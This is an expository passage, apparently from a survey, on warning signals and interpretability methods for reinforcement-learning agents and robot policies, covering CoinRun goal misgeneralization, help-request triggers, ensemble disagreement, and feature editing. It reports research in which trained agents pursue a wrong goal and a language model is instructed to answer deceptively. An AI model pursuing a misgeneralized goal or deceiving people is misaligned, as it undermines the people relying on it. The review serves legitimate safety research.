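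The most accurate detector was also the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, a delay that AUC does not measure. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out normal flights, and many faulty steps scored higher than normal ones without reaching that threshold.

They also scored fault-free flights as if a fault had begun a third of the way through. Disagreement reached an AUC of about 0.67 on these imaginary faults because it tends to rise later in a flight. The researchers removed this effect from the AUCs above by comparing each faulty step with a normal step at the same point in a flight. A similar drift could affect the score of any alarm meant to predict when agents fail, including one for falls in CoinRun if falls cluster in certain parts of a level.

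A good result on one kind of change is weak evidence about the others. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort changes by their source: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how rewards arise. A new arrangement of walls and lava counts here as a change in the starting state. In their own grid experiments and in published benchmarks, no learning method did best under every kind of change. They tested how well agents perform and recover, not whether value functions detect the change, so the work doesn't settle whether disagreement is a good warning signal. It does limit what one can conclude from Kenton and Sedlmeier, whose tests rearranged the environment without changing its physics.

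Two other recent studies looked at failure instead of novelty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested uncertainty measures on language-model agents doing long tasks, across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a task, no measure predicted failure with an average AUC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, rose to 0.85 once the task was over. Combining the measures didn't give an earlier warning. These agents have no value functions in the sense used here, but the pattern resembles CoinRun, where prediction was easiest just before the fall.

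*ANCHOR* (2026) examined a different kind of catastrophe, in which an agent trained on recorded data collapses when it starts to practice in the live task. The researchers tested whether changes in the agent's Q-values could predict the collapse. One measure counted how often the current Q-network gave the agent's new action a higher value than the old one, while a later version of the network ranked them the other way. Although this measure used information from 400,000 further steps of training in the live task, it did not reliably predict which agents would collapse.

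## Asking for help when the coin has moved

A warning is useful only if it leads to action. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent call on a more capable agent whenever its own uncertainty was high, and measured how often the character then reached the coin.

The test levels come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was at a random place that the character could reach. The trained agent still ran and jumped skillfully to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. The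 test is similar to moving the lava, except that the moved object is worth reaching instead of avoiding.

An agent that ignores the coin still collects it quite often, because the coin may lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, tested an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that this small gap may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

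The coin made no discernible difference to the value function either. Langosco and colleagues compared its average output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, and found much higher values at the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases, although the value peaked just in front of the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to the end wall. Policy entropy and value disagreement may therefore reflect two different mistakes in the same agent.

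### Five triggers

Trinh and colleagues trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert on levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever a trigger fired, the expert chose the action for that one step. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and any other outcome earned 0.

All the triggers used the weak agent's action distribution. The policy network outputs a raw score for each action, called a *logit*, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. At each step, the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

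| Trigger | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Entropy | the policy entropy is high |
| Maximum probability | even the likeliest action has a low probability |
| Sampled probability | the action it drew has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | even the highest logit is low |
| Sampled logit | the logit of the action it drew is low |

Logits contain information that probabilities don't. Suppose three actions have logits of 5, 1 and 1. The most likely action has a probability of 0.96, and the entropy is 0.18 nats. Subtracting 3 from every logit lowers the highest logit from 5 to 2 but doesn't change the probabilities or the entropy, so only the logit triggers could respond. The sampled triggers also depend on luck, because an agent that draws an unlikely action may ask for help in a situation it has met many times.

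The researchers based their thresholds on the training levels. They recorded each measure at every step and computed its percentiles. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for example, the agent asks for help when its confidence is lower than it was in at least 80% of training steps.

On the levels with the moved coin, each percentile led to almost exactly the same percentage of requests: the 20th to about 20%, and so on. This match suggests that moving the coin barely changed how confident the agent was overall. If it had made the agent much less sure, far more than 20% of steps would have crossed the threshold. (The comparison isn't exact, because the expert's actions also changed which situations the agent reached.)

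Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 level seeds and plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. They did not subtract a penalty for asking, because the value of a supervisor's time relative to the harm from a mistake varies so much between applications. One trigger is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it at the same rate of asking.

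### Questions at the right-hand wall

All five triggers raised the reward above what the weak agent earned alone, even when the agent asked for help very rarely, and none did significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the wall, so the agent had never stood there with no coin and the level still running. High uncertainty at the wall is a reasonable response to a new situation, but it comes after the agent has passed the coin.

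Help at the wall presumably raised the reward because the expert could sometimes lead the character back. A warning about lava has to come before the character falls in, because nobody can lead it back afterward.

Comparing the triggers with an agent that gets no help makes them look better than they are, because an expert's advice can improve the result whatever prompts it. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a baseline that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. It clearly beat all five triggers.

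Asking at random probably has an advantage because it leads the agent to ask early. If an agent takes ten steps to approach and pass the coin, and asks at random on 10% of steps, the chance that it asks at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no advice before it has passed the coin.

The researchers also tried Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a method that looks for unusual observations instead of hesitant actions. It trains a network φ to map ordinary observations to points close to a fixed center c, so that they fit into as small a sphere as possible. The anomaly score of a new observation x is its distance from the center:

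score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training the detector requires no examples of anomalies. One version received the raw image, and another received the output of the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's policy network. The raw-image version barely beat the action-based triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters. The version with internal features did better, but only about as well as asking at random. It asked for help throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

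### What the features leave out

Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two more networks directly on the levels with the moved coin, to choose at each step between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Designers could rarely use such a *help policy*, because training it requires advance access to the conditions the agent will face. But its performance gives an idea of how well requests for help can be timed using a given input.

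| Input to the help policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both help policies earned far more than asking at random, and more than the expert did alone. Only the first asked because of the coin. The second tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so getting the expert's advice there helped it collect coins without detecting them. As with memorized actions, a system for requesting help can score well without responding to what makes help necessary.

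The researchers conclude that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin. If so, no signal that uses only those features could have flagged it. Write f(x) for the features that the network computes from an image x, and g for any further calculation, such as entropy, an anomaly score or a trained help policy. If adding a coin to the image leaves the features unchanged, then

f(x with coin) = f(x without coin), so g(f(x with coin)) = g(f(x without coin))

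This holds for every g. An ensemble of separately trained networks could in principle do better, because its members don't share one set of features. But if they all trained on levels with the coin at the wall, none of them needed to represent the coin.

The evidence that the features omit the coin is indirect. The second help policy's rates of 6.1% and 13.4% differ, so its input contained something that varied with the coin's presence, even if that was only the terrain. The features might also contain a faint trace of the coin that the policy didn't use because ledges were an easier cue. Settling the question would require inspecting the network's features directly.

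*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of missing information. It estimated the uncertainty of a pretrained robot policy through an added output network. On ten tasks, it changed the instruction from specific to vague, kept the camera images and the robot's position fixed, and measured uncertainty before the robot moved. With a plain output network, the estimates were nearly constant. When the network also received the policy's internal encoding of the images and instructions, the same estimation methods showed uncertainty rising with vagueness, except for one method whose estimate was already at its maximum.

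An agent trained with the coin at the wall has no incentive to represent the coin, because going right earns the same reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a more general result. Suppose that rewards are scaled so each level is worth between 0 and 1, and that the two goals come apart in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, it can stop at such an agent whenever

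α ≤ ε

The theorem shows only that this can happen. In practice, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find useful levels without knowing what to vary. During training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, so an agent that ignores the coin would see more and more levels where the coin has moved. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralization, apart from a small error. In their experiments, current methods of this kind reduced it but did not always prevent it. Designers must also be able to generate such levels before deployment. Where they can't,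 the researchers suggest having the agent ask for help instead. But without such levels in training, the agent has had no reason to learn the features that a good request would depend on.

### A missed coin is not a hazard

An agent that misses the coin loses a reward but comes to no harm, so applying the result to danger takes a further argument, and that argument doesn't work for every hazard. CoinRun's lava appears in different places from level to level, and touching it ends the run without a reward. An agent that couldn't detect lava would do badly in training, so training on reward favors representing it. Trinh and colleagues report no evidence that the weak agent failed to represent lava.

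The coin is a closer parallel to hazards that always appeared with some other cue in training. In the single map used by Leike and colleagues, for example, the lava was always in the same cells. A network could learn to avoid those cells without representing the lava, and entropy computed from its features would then stay low when the lava moved. Entropy could also stay low for a hazard that training never included. These are predictions from the coin result, and Trinh and colleagues did not test them.

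### Twenty-three methods in nineteen environments

Results from one game and one kind of change are limited evidence about asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents a broader test, YRC-Bench. The paper compares 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-manipulation tasks. It evaluates more than 2,600 policies for deciding when a novice agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back.

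This time, each step under the expert's control subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that left every step to the expert would end up with about zero. The benchmark's score is the area under the curve of reward against α, for values of α up to 1, so a good method has to work whether the penalty is small or large.

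The novice had no access to the expert or the test tasks during training, so the researchers chose thresholds by simulating the test on the training tasks. They used a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert, then kept the threshold that worked best for this pair.

No method came first in more than three environments, and even three wins may be luck. If each winner were drawn at random from 23 equally good methods, we would expect about one method to win three or more times. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in the simulated test, was again among the strong performers.

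Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies on the test tasks, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone doesn't seem to learn much about when it needs help, at least not in a form that another network can easily use. The benchmark's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin.

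Choosing the thresholds with full knowledge of the test tasks made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. But replacing the simple rules with help policies trained on the test tasks brought large gains in ten environments. A rule that compares one number with one threshold may therefore be too simple, even with a well-chosen threshold.

In the comparison between signals, entropy and other logit-based measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues, whose best detector was Deep SVDD run on internal features. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple signals are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how the environment looks.

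The comparison may also be unfair to Deep SVDD, which ran with its software's default settings, without tuning. The paper describes the detector inconsistently. In the main text, the novice hands over control when an observation is unusual, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the code followed the appendix, the novice would have asked for help in the most ordinary situations.

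### Two good moves

A policy's entropy may be high because the agent lacks experience or because it has several good options. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues) shows this on a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles. The spread of choices across several trained agents, which the paper measures, has the same weakness as the entropy of a single policy.

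Each agent votes for a move, and the variance of the vote counts measures uncertainty. Suppose ten agents can go up, down, left or right. If all ten vote for the same move, the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 18.75. A split of 3, 3, 2 and 2 has a variance of 0.25, so low variance means high uncertainty.

On a diagonal from the goal, going up may be as good as going right. The votes then split into 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the variance drops to 6.25. The study's maps show bands of apparent uncertainty along these diagonals, but Eilers and colleagues point out that moves there are no more dangerous than elsewhere.

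Their remedy subtracts the part of the uncertainty unrelated to novelty. They measured the uncertainty with an obstacle of an unknown type on the grid, measured it again with a familiar obstacle in its place, and used the difference as the new signal.

| Monitor | Average chance of missing the hazard | Average chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | none |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.39% | 11.5% |
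| Uncertainty after subtraction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Subtraction cut the misses by more than a third with about the same number of false alarms. The calculation assumes that an agent always gets around the obstacle once the alarm goes off. It also requires someone to know which object to replace, which is much of what an alarm is meant to detect.

The uncorrected signal did well here too, reducing the misses to less than a tenth. Unlike the coin, the unknown obstacle lay in the way of agents that had learned to avoid obstacles, and it looked new. This is evidence that disagreement about actions can help with a real hazard, but the hazard was also the only novel thing on the grid, so the result doesn't show whether the signal responded to danger or novelty.

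In robotics, several good options may be completely different movements. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a policy can produce very different actions for the same observation even in a successful run, so the variance of its actions alone reveals little about uncertainty. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either one. The entropy of its sampled actions was much higher on this task than on others.

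The total spread of actions has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each plan + variance between plans

Suppose the robot reaches for a pot at position −1 half the time and for one at +1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The total variance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Almost all of it comes from the choice of pot, although either pot would be fine and the robot would reach it precisely.

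Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore tried to measure only the first part. Their robot policies use *flow matching*, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of actions. A velocity field v determines how the numbers move at each stage τ, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished actions. With d numbers in the sequence, the uncertainty is

U = ((1 − τ)²/τ) × (d + (1 − τ) × div v)

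The divergence, div v, is negative where neighboring points move closer together. If all the points converge on exactly the same actions, the divergence equals −d/(1 − τ), and U is zero. On the task with the two pots, this measure rose only modestly. The robot used it to decide how many actions to carry out before looking again and replanning. It succeeded in 75% of runs, the same as with entropy, but made 14.7% fewer decisions.

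Entropy can also become worse at detecting new situations as an agent trains. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained CoinRun agents on four levels each and used entropy to tell those levels from new ones. They compared only the eight of 40 agents that reached the maximum reward. These agents had a median AUC of 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76), compared with 0.74 for snapshots of the same agents after the first training update.

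The method was based on the idea that practice makes an agent more decisive in familiar situations. Entropy did fall during training, but practice can't explain why the early snapshots did best, because an agent has had almost none after one update. The researchers suggest that the network starts with general features of the image, then concentrates on those that matter for reward. If the agent gradually stops representing whatever doesn't affect its reward, that could plausibly explain the missing coin too.

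### Robots that falter before they fail

Policy uncertainty has worked better as a warning in recent work on robots. Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects in ten simulated tasks progressively further from their usual positions. The robot's success rate fell from 99.6% to 89.8%, 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2%, and average uncertainty rose each time. Late in the flow, when the actions were almost fully generated, their measure also had a correlation of 0.88 with action entropy over the course of a task. The result therefore supports using action uncertainty in general as a warning, not just their measure.

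Still, the size of the shift affected both numbers, so a signal that responded only to novelty would have produced the same pattern. Uncertainty was higher in the later stages of failed runs, which leaves less time to act. Replanning according to the uncertainty also helped only a little, raising average success across the four shifts to 49.2%, from 47.2% with replanning at fixed intervals.

Other studies report earlier warnings. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2026) measures how far the velocity field deviates from an ideal, even contraction toward one set of actions. This signal identified failing runs well before they ended, and matched or beat methods that need extra training or many repeated samples. The detector in *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's actions. It measures how much each planned sequence contradicts the one before it and how large the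 planned movements are. A trained network turns these measurements into a probability of failure at every step, and it raised alarms before the failures became visible.

These results are compatible with the coin experiment because the agents fail in different ways. *ActProbe* lists failures such as robots hesitating at critical moments or drifting off task. Langosco and colleagues would call at least some of these capability failures, in which the agent no longer knows how to do anything useful, and such failures can show up in its actions. The CoinRun agent ran competently past the coin on its way to a place it had reached thousands of times, so its actions gave little sign of a problem. By the same reasoning, action uncertainty might help detect a robot that hesitates near a hazard, but not one that mistakes the hazard for a shortcut.

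A signal can also correlate well with success overall but be a poor guide to a particular situation. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimated a robot policy's uncertainty from the distance between its internal features and those of its training demonstrations, and handed the most uncertain cases to a stronger policy. Their method did about as well as using disagreement between two separately trained policies. But they found that a signal can score well on the standard evaluation mainly by identifying which *tasks* have few demonstrations. The evaluation is a weak test of whether the signal can identify the situations within a task where the robot will fail, because chance differences between runs obscure the pattern.

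Their formula makes the dependence on features explicit. For a single training example, it reduces to

u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ)

where k measures similarity, from 0 for completely different features to 1 for identical ones, and λ is a small constant such as 0.001. Completely different features give an uncertainty of 1. Identical features give 0.001, even if the two scenes differ in a way that the network has failed to represent.

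When Keller and colleagues changed the camera image, the instruction or the robot's state, their method detected most of the changes at least as well as the ensemble did. Features taken after the network had combined its inputs could even reveal an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. The moved coin is a similar case, since the agent had often seen coins and the middle of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. Such detection still depends on the network representing the new combination differently from the old ones, which ordinary training does not ensure.

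## Looking inside a value function for the hazard

Uncertainty is indirect evidence of whether a network represents a hazard. Researchers can also search for the representation in the network's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers compute from each image. They can then alter the network to test whether its behavior depends on what they found. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did both with a CoinRun agent.

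This approach could reveal mistakes that disagreement misses. Analyzing where the confidently wrong agent in the corridor got its value of 0.70 should point to the lava.

### From a value estimate back to a buzzsaw

The agent trained with PPO for about two billion steps on randomly generated levels. It received one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin at the end of the level, so the value function V estimated the chance of finishing, discounted slightly for delay. The hazards included lava, moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws.

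*Attribution* divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it. Hilton and colleagues applied it to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, whose 32 channels each respond to certain visual patterns. If A(x) is this layer's activations on an image x, and F is the rest of the calculation, then V(x) = F(A(x)).

A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is how fast V changes as that activation increases. This fails when the effect has leveled off. Suppose a buzzsaw activation lowers V by 0.3 as it rises from 0 to 1, and has no further effect above 1. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the buzzsaw an attribution of zero even though it lowered V by 0.3.

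The researchers therefore used *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

attribution = A(x) × (average gradient of F between 0 and A(x))

In the example, the average gradient is −0.15, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct −0.3. The attributions for all channels and positions add up to V(x) − F(0), which is the whole estimate minus a fixed baseline.

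The team isolated features by computing attributions for a few thousand images and applying non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of numbers as a few recurring patterns. Most patterns were close to a single channel. They labeled each pattern by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. In one example, the four main features were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent's character and enemies moving right.

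A coin feature emerged even though the coin was always at the end of the level, so the conclusion that a CoinRun agent's features omit the coin may not hold for every agent. A longer list of 16 labeled features includes several for platform edges but none for lava. An agent could avoid lava by responding to ledges, but this would fail if the lava were on flat ground.

Hilton and colleagues also looked for steps where the value function was wrong, by comparing its predictions with how the agent's actions turned out. At one step, the estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% and then recovered. Attribution traced most of the drop to the agent's own character, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The network had mistaken the character for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also in view but contributed less to the drop.

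The drop was too brief to affect the agent's behavior, but it supports the idea that the value function responds to whatever activates the buzzsaw feature. The evidence is imperfect because most features in that image had both large positive and large negative attributions, which the researchers could not explain.

Recognizing buzzsaws did not always save the agent. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. The agent had no memory, so it could respond only to hazards in the current image.

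### Blinding the agent to one hazard

The researchers then edited the network so that it could no longer use the buzzsaw feature. Let v be the direction of that feature in the space of 32 channels. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for example, it turns (3, 5) into (0, 5). Building P into the weights of the next layer stops the buzzsaw signal from going any further. Because v was nearly a single channel, the edit was almost the same as disconnecting that channel.

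The team made a second agent blind to enemies moving left, and ran every agent on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the share of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
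| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common without making any other kind of failure more common. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

Before the edit, the evidence was only that the feature was active and the value estimate was lower when buzzsaws were in view. A feature that the agent never used to avoid buzzsaws could produce the same correlation, but removing it would have left buzzsaw failures near 0.37%. If the edit had just damaged the network, failures of every kind should have risen. Neither happened, and the same operation on a different feature left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%. The agent must have been using this feature to avoid buzzsaws in particular.

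The levels with invisible buzzsaws show how the agent performs when it is completely blind to them. The edit produced (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of that effect. Repeating the procedure reached only about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes judging such interventions by completeness, meaning how much of the target they remove, and selectivity, or how little else they disturb. The buzzsaw edit was selective but incomplete. Someone who monitored only this feature could therefore conclude that the agent had missed a buzzsaw when another part of the network had detected it.

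The edit tested the agent's behavior, and attribution examined its value estimate. Hazard recognition requires both, and here the two results agree. The buzzsaws changed position from level to level, much as in the moved-hazard test, but their appearance stayed the same. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network identifies objects from small configurations of pixels, so a buzzsaw drawn differently might not activate the feature.

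### More levels, clearer features

The researchers trained more agents on fixed sets of levels, two for each set size. Two researchers then scored eight features of each agent on whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value sensibly. The table shows the average scores.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
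| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance barely distinguished them. But an agent trained on 100 levels seemed to act almost purely from memory. Its value function rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorized how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

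Hilton and colleagues propose the *diversity hypothesis* that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the interpretable features were object detectors. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They scored interpretability subjectively, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The scorers could sometimes guess from the value curves how many levels an agent had been trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

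The result is also relevant to the CoinRun alarm built from five value functions. Those agents trained on 200 levels or fewer, a range in which Hilton and colleagues found few readable features. The two studies used different versions of the game, but the comparison suggests that the value functions' disagreement was more likely due to poorly learned situations than to lava.

### When a map misleads

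Attribution maps are easy to overinterpret. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the highlight did not move with it.

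Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental support. Part of the problem is that many maps are made by blurring or masking pixels, which creates images the game could never produce. The researchers recommend changing the game itself, for example by moving an object, and checking whether the map changes as the explanation predicts.

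Hilton and colleagues' maps were sometimes inconsistent, with the buzzsaw feature raising the value at one position and lowering it at the next. They suspect this happens because some objects tend to appear together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, one network could add 1 for each object, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would be equally accurate, but the second one's map would make the wall look harmful.

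A map is therefore a good source of hypotheses that still need testing. The buzzsaw result does not depend on trusting the map, because the map only determined which feature to remove, and the evidence came from the agent's failures after the removal.

### Readable but unused

A second objection is that the network may not use a feature even when the feature's meaning is clear. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the network uses the property to produce its output.

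Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents with unused features in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the best possible score without using the image. Some of Norton's agents had a few active neurons that looked like a compact summary of the game, but switching them off did not change the score. In two other agents, switching off such neurons reduced the score to zero. Only this intervention distinguished agents that relied on those neurons from agents that did not.

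A probe can also recover a value-like signal that does not drive behavior. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations, not from rewards. A linear probe predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But the probe's output barely changed when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, so it was probably based on the picture alone. When they shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with further progress, the robot did not act as if it were further along.

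Researchers can again answer this objection by intervening. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this in a language model instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features.

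Probes can also miss parts of a network that affect its output. In networks that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some internal parts changed the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from those parts. A probe's failure to find a lava feature would therefore be weak evidence that the network has none.

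### Rejected routes in Sokoban

Two studies from 2025 applied probes and interventions to reinforcement-learning agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto each square. Together the predictions form a map of the agent's plan. In some levels, the map first showed a short but blocked route, then a longer one that worked.

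To test whether the plans affected the agent's behavior, the researchers added the probes' direction vectors to the activations. They marked a short route as "never" and the start of a longer route with the appropriate direction. In the network's last layer, this made the agent take the longer route in 98.8% of levels when the change concerned its own path and in 80.6% when it concerned a box. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

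*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar agent. Certain channels store planned moves as positive values at the squares where the moves will happen. The network extends paths of these moves forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can replace them. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

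The researchers compare these channels to a Q function because they carry information about good and bad outcomes from the end of a route back to the choice at its start. This is evidence that an agent can reject a route because of what lies further along it, rather than only turning away from adjacent obstacles by reflex.

But a wall blocks a move without making it harmful. The closest thing to lava in Sokoban is a box stuck in a corner, and Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the level. Their interventions therefore show that plans control behavior, but don't test whether the network represents irreversible mistakes. Researchers could run a counterpart to the buzzsaw edit by looking for a "stuck box" feature, removing it, and checking whether the agent makes more levels unsolvable.

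### The price of looking inside

These methods need different things from ensemble disagreement.

| Method | Access to the network | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs only | Several trained networks |
| Attribution | Activations and gradients | Sample images and a person to label the features |
| Probing | Activations | Examples labeled with the property |
| Feature editing | Permission to change weights or activations | A candidate feature and a safe place to let the agent fail |

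The last requirement is hard to meet. The agent blind to buzzsaws hit them in about 1,276 of its 10,000 test levels, which is acceptable in a video game but not with a car or a patient. Labels can also be difficult to obtain. Bush and colleagues could compute theirs automatically from 3,000 recorded episodes, but someone has to know what a hazard is before they can label it.

Once the labels exist, a single network may be enough for monitoring. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept features whose names, such as "gripper closing next", still described them accurately on new runs. On one simulated robot policy, an alarm trained on the named features predicted failure with an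 AUC of 0.991 and false alarms in 3% of successful runs. An alarm trained on the full activations reached 0.988, with false alarms in 6%.

The names were less reliable as explanations. For another policy, the written diagnosis identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The researchers also intervened only on features for upcoming movements. They did not intervene on features for the state of the world, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl, and a hazard feature would be one of these.

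Predicting failure is harder when the warning must come early enough for the robot to recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, scored a similar alarm only on the period when recovery was still possible and found an AUC of 0.71. At a low threshold, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. At a high threshold, those figures fell to 33% and 14%. The researchers did not intervene on the features, so the signals may accompany failure without contributing to it.

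An ensemble needs no labels or list of hazards, so it can respond to a danger that nobody anticipated if its networks disagree about it. A buzzsaw detector covers only buzzsaws, but it can remain useful after they become familiar and the networks disagree about them less.

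## Offline agents that avoid lava after training on wrong rewards

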